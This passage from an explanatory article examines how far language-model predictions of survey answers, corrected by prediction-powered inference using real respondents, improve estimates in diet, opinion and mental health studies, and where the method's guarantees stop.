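| Correlation $r$ | Worth with the best $\lambda$ | Worth with $\lambda = 1$ |
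|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 103 | 60 |
| 0.35 | 114 | 77 |
| 0.50 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 196 | 167 |
| 0.90 | 526 | 500 |

If $\lambda$ is 1 and the correlation is below 0.5, the correction makes the estimate less precise than the interviews alone, because it adds the noise of poor predictions. Tuning $\lambda$ prevents this by giving a weak model's predictions less weight.

A team can use the same formula to plan a study. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses it to plan a blood pressure study based on NHANES, the US health survey that served as the benchmark for simulated depression scores. At a correlation of 0.35, for example, a team that needs the precision of 200 human answers would have to collect about 176.

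### A test on diet and opinion surveys

Krsteski and colleagues tested the correction on three questions. The first was the average energy intake of about 8,500 people in NHANES who had listed everything they ate in the past day. The answer was 1,766 kilocalories. The other two came from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's opinion survey, and asked people how their standard of living compared with their parents' and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Between 640 and 700 people had answered each of these two questions.

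Four models (GPT-4o mini and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters) predicted the answers. The researchers then drew 100 people's real answers for the correction and treated everyone else as if they had not replied. The table averages the results over the three questions. Errors are percentages of the true value, and gains are changes in effective sample size. Two of the paper's averages for the tuned gain do not match its figures for the individual questions, so the last column is recalculated from those figures.

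| How the model made its predictions | Error, uncorrected | Error, $\lambda=1$ | Error, tuned | Gain, $\lambda=1$ | Gain, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographic details | 56% | 11% | 4% | −32% | 4.5% |
| Prompt with a persona based on past answers | 51% | 9% | 5% | −36% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the survey | 35% | 7% | 3% | −37% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on other opinion questions | 86% | 19% | 3% | −43% | 1.6% |

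Krsteski and colleagues report uncorrected errors of 24 to 86 percent, but the 24 percent comes from a baseline that used no language model and instead reused the previous day's diet or picked opinion answers at random. With tuning, the average error was about 5 percent or less for every method. With $\lambda = 1$, 100 human answers combined with the model's were only as informative as 57 to 68 human answers alone, so the team would have done better to ignore the model.

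Most of the fall in error from around 50 percent to 5 percent comes from the human answers, not the models. The average tuning weight was 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. At 0.05, the corrected estimate is nearly the same as the average of the 100 human answers, which would have been unbiased on its own. The gain in effective sample size measures what the models contributed.

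The largest gain, averaged across the four models, was 14 percent, for diet with personas. The best model, Mistral 7B, reached 26 percent. The personas drew on what each person had reported eating before, so the method needs earlier answers from everyone in the pool, which panel surveys have but most depression studies do not. With demographic details alone, the gain for diet was 6 percent.

A team can also use some of its human answers to fine-tune the model, which may improve the predictions. It cannot use the same answers to measure the model's error, because a model predicts the answers it was trained on unusually well. The measured error would be too small, and the team would subtract too little.

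Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning the model and correcting its answers. The error was lowest when 20 percent went to fine-tuning and 80 percent to correction. Precision improved most when 80 percent went to fine-tuning, but that split had a larger error and its results varied widely. The researchers recommend using 60 to 80 percent for correction.

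### Why individual predictions are weak

The correlation is low mainly because people with the same background differ. In the diet survey, the predictions for individuals were off by 815 to 1,418 kilocalories on average, depending on the method. Krsteski and colleagues found that intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories in one group of White women aged 66 to 70 who weighed 60 to 70 kilograms and followed no special diet. A model given only these background facts cannot tell the women apart.

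Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured how much predicted answers increased the effective sample size for 83 questions, including 46 health questions from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey. That survey had 78,132 respondents, and about 3.2 million census survey records supplied background data on people outside it. For averages on the health questions, the best language model increased the effective sample size by 2.6 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between predicted and actual answers. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the survey increased it by 12.2 percent.

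Mental health was harder to predict than general health. Even the conventional models, trained on more than six million past records, gained only 4 to 6 percent on mental health questions in a typical year, while the gain for self-rated health reached about 35 percent. Gains were usually even smaller for regression coefficients, which researchers need to compare groups, for example to see whether depression differs by race among people at the same income.

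Larger simulated samples have not produced much larger gains. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a test of the mixed-subjects design that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combination was equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. Better models may improve on this, but people give different answers to the same question on different days, and no model can predict that variation from their background.

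### A group with 20 respondents

If a study has 20 Black patients and the generated answers have a correlation of 0.35 with the human answers, the correction would at best make the sample as informative as one of about 23 patients. If six of the 20 name money, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 10 to 50 percent, and the correction would at best narrow it to about 11 to 49 percent.

The researcher would probably not get even that, because the best tuning weight depends on the correlation, which the researcher has to estimate from the same 20 people. *PPI++* reported that its intervals always improve on those from human answers alone. Mani and colleagues showed that this holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the tuned estimate is more precise than the human average only if

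$$|r| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}},$$

which is 0.24 for 20 respondents. At a correlation of 0.35, the 20 answers would be worth about 21. At 0.16, the figure that the health survey implies, they would be worth slightly less than 20.

The intervals also tend to be too narrow, because the usual calculation treats the estimated weight as if it were known. This makes a model whose predictions are unrelated to the answers appear to add about 5 percent to a sample of 20, and about 1 percent to a sample of 100. Many of the gains Krsteski and colleagues report for the Supreme Court question are about 1 percent, so they may not be real. In an experiment on protein data, where the correlation was high, at 0.81, 95 percent intervals from 20 observations contained the true value only 87 percent of the time.

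A researcher can avoid this by estimating the weight on one half of the sample and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves. But this raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 respondents. With so few people, the researcher cannot tell whether the model meets that threshold, because an observed correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7.

Correcting every group by the whole sample's error avoids the problem of small numbers in each group, but as with the simulated depression scores, it leaves groups with unusual errors wrong. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everyone in the diet survey, the error fell in six of the seven groups they checked, including Black and Mexican American respondents, but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women.

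Small groups may benefit more if the researcher gives up the guarantee. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, count a model as worth 20 respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average over many questions, as the answers of 20 random people. Sixteen models were worth 6 to 23 respondents on older surveys and 7 to 49 on recent polls, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best. A researcher who weights a model's prediction as that many respondents can add that number to the number of real respondents.

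This kind of gain is equivalent to adding a fixed number of people, whereas rectification adds a percentage of the sample. With 10,000 respondents, a model worth 23 people adds almost nothing, while a 2.6 percent gain from rectification is worth 260. With 20 respondents, the same model would more than double the effective sample.

In weekly American polls, the best model's estimate for a typical subgroup was as informative as a sample of 27 respondents. Including the real result for the whole population in the prompt raised this to 163, mostly because the model's errors for the subgroup and the whole population were similar and largely canceled out. This works only if the model's predicted gap between the group and everyone else is about right. In the audit of simulated depression scores, the Black–White gap disappeared or reversed, so the same method would have misled a researcher. Many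 of the poll subgroups were also defined by party, ideology or past vote, which predict political answers much better than they predict depression.

The average also hides large errors on some questions. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and a researcher cannot know in advance whether a question about suicidal thoughts is among them. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for populations with little presence online and for individual questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

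### What the correction leaves uncorrected

The guarantee covers only the corrected statistic, such as an average, because the correction doesn't change the generated answers. In the example of 200 interviews, the corrected share of patients who name money is 30 percent, but 40 percent of the generated patients still name it. A researcher who quotes the generated answers, reads them for themes or counts something else in them will still get the original bias, so each new statistic needs its own correction.

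The formula works on numbers, so researchers must first turn each written answer into a number, such as 1 if it mentions money, using the same rule for human and generated texts. For the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues used software that matched each food to a nutrition database and added up the calories.

*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) extends the approach to new texts that a model writes, each based on one real text. The method weights the synthetic data by how closely their statistics track those of the real data. It again gives a valid estimate of a chosen quantity, but the synthetic texts can still misrepresent the people they imitate.

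The guarantee also does not cover a classifier trained on generated posts. The classifier learns from the wording of each post, which does not change when researchers subtract 10 points from an average. Adding real posts to the training data, as in the suicide studies that mixed in 30 percent, may help the classifier but is not a correction in this sense. Researchers can build the correction into the fitting of a simple model such as a logistic regression. This gives them valid coefficients, which describe how a trait relates to an outcome in the population, but does not guarantee that the model will judge a particular patient correctly. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* lists classifying individual documents among the cases its method does not serve.

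Rectification is probably more useful in mental health research when the model labels real text than when it simulates participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* notes that gains may be larger for text and images, where the answer is mostly in the material itself. Suppose a team has 10,000 real forum posts and wants to know what share express suicidal thoughts. A model labels all of them, and clinicians label a random 200. If the model's labels had a correlation of 0.8 with the clinicians', the rectified estimate would be as precise as one based on more than 500 clinical labels alone.

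The correction assumes that the human answers are accurate and come from the population the researcher wants to describe. People who volunteer to talk about depression may differ from those who keep it private. If 30 percent of volunteers but 40 percent of all patients would name money, even a perfect correction will give 30 percent. Wei and Zhu caution that the method does not remove the bias that arises when people refuse to take part or the survey never reaches them.

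### Whether small gains are worth having

Supporters reply that a small gain is still worthwhile when it costs little. For the health survey that Wei and Zhu used, an average gain of 2.6 percent is equivalent to about 2,000 extra interviews, and the 12.2 percent gain from conventional models is equivalent to about 9,500. Everyone who later analyzes the survey could benefit from these gains.

Language models have a clearer advantage when a question is new, because conventional models need past answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini's predictions of people's ratings of their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about the same as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people. A conventional model trained on 100 people reached 0.33. By the ceiling formula, those correlations correspond to gains of about 24 and 12 percent. Self-rated health was among the easiest outcomes to predict,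 so the gain for a new question about depression would probably be smaller.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* asks whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure the model's error would be just as satisfied using those answers alone. In a study of 100 patients, the answer is often yes. A 3 percent gain in effective sample size saves three interviews, but the team has to set up the model, find background data on thousands of other patients and explain the method to reviewers. A 14 percent gain would save about 12 interviews, which matters more when patients have to talk about a suicide attempt in each one.

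*Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric analysis, concludes that simulated subjects can add to what researchers learn from real ones but not fully replace them. Rectification cannot be done without real subjects, because it measures the model's error on their answers and subtracts it. Every team that uses the method therefore also audits its model.

Wei and Zhu suggest using that audit while a survey is still running. The first interviews would show which questions and groups the model predicts well, and the team could then send its remaining interviewers to the people the model predicts badly.
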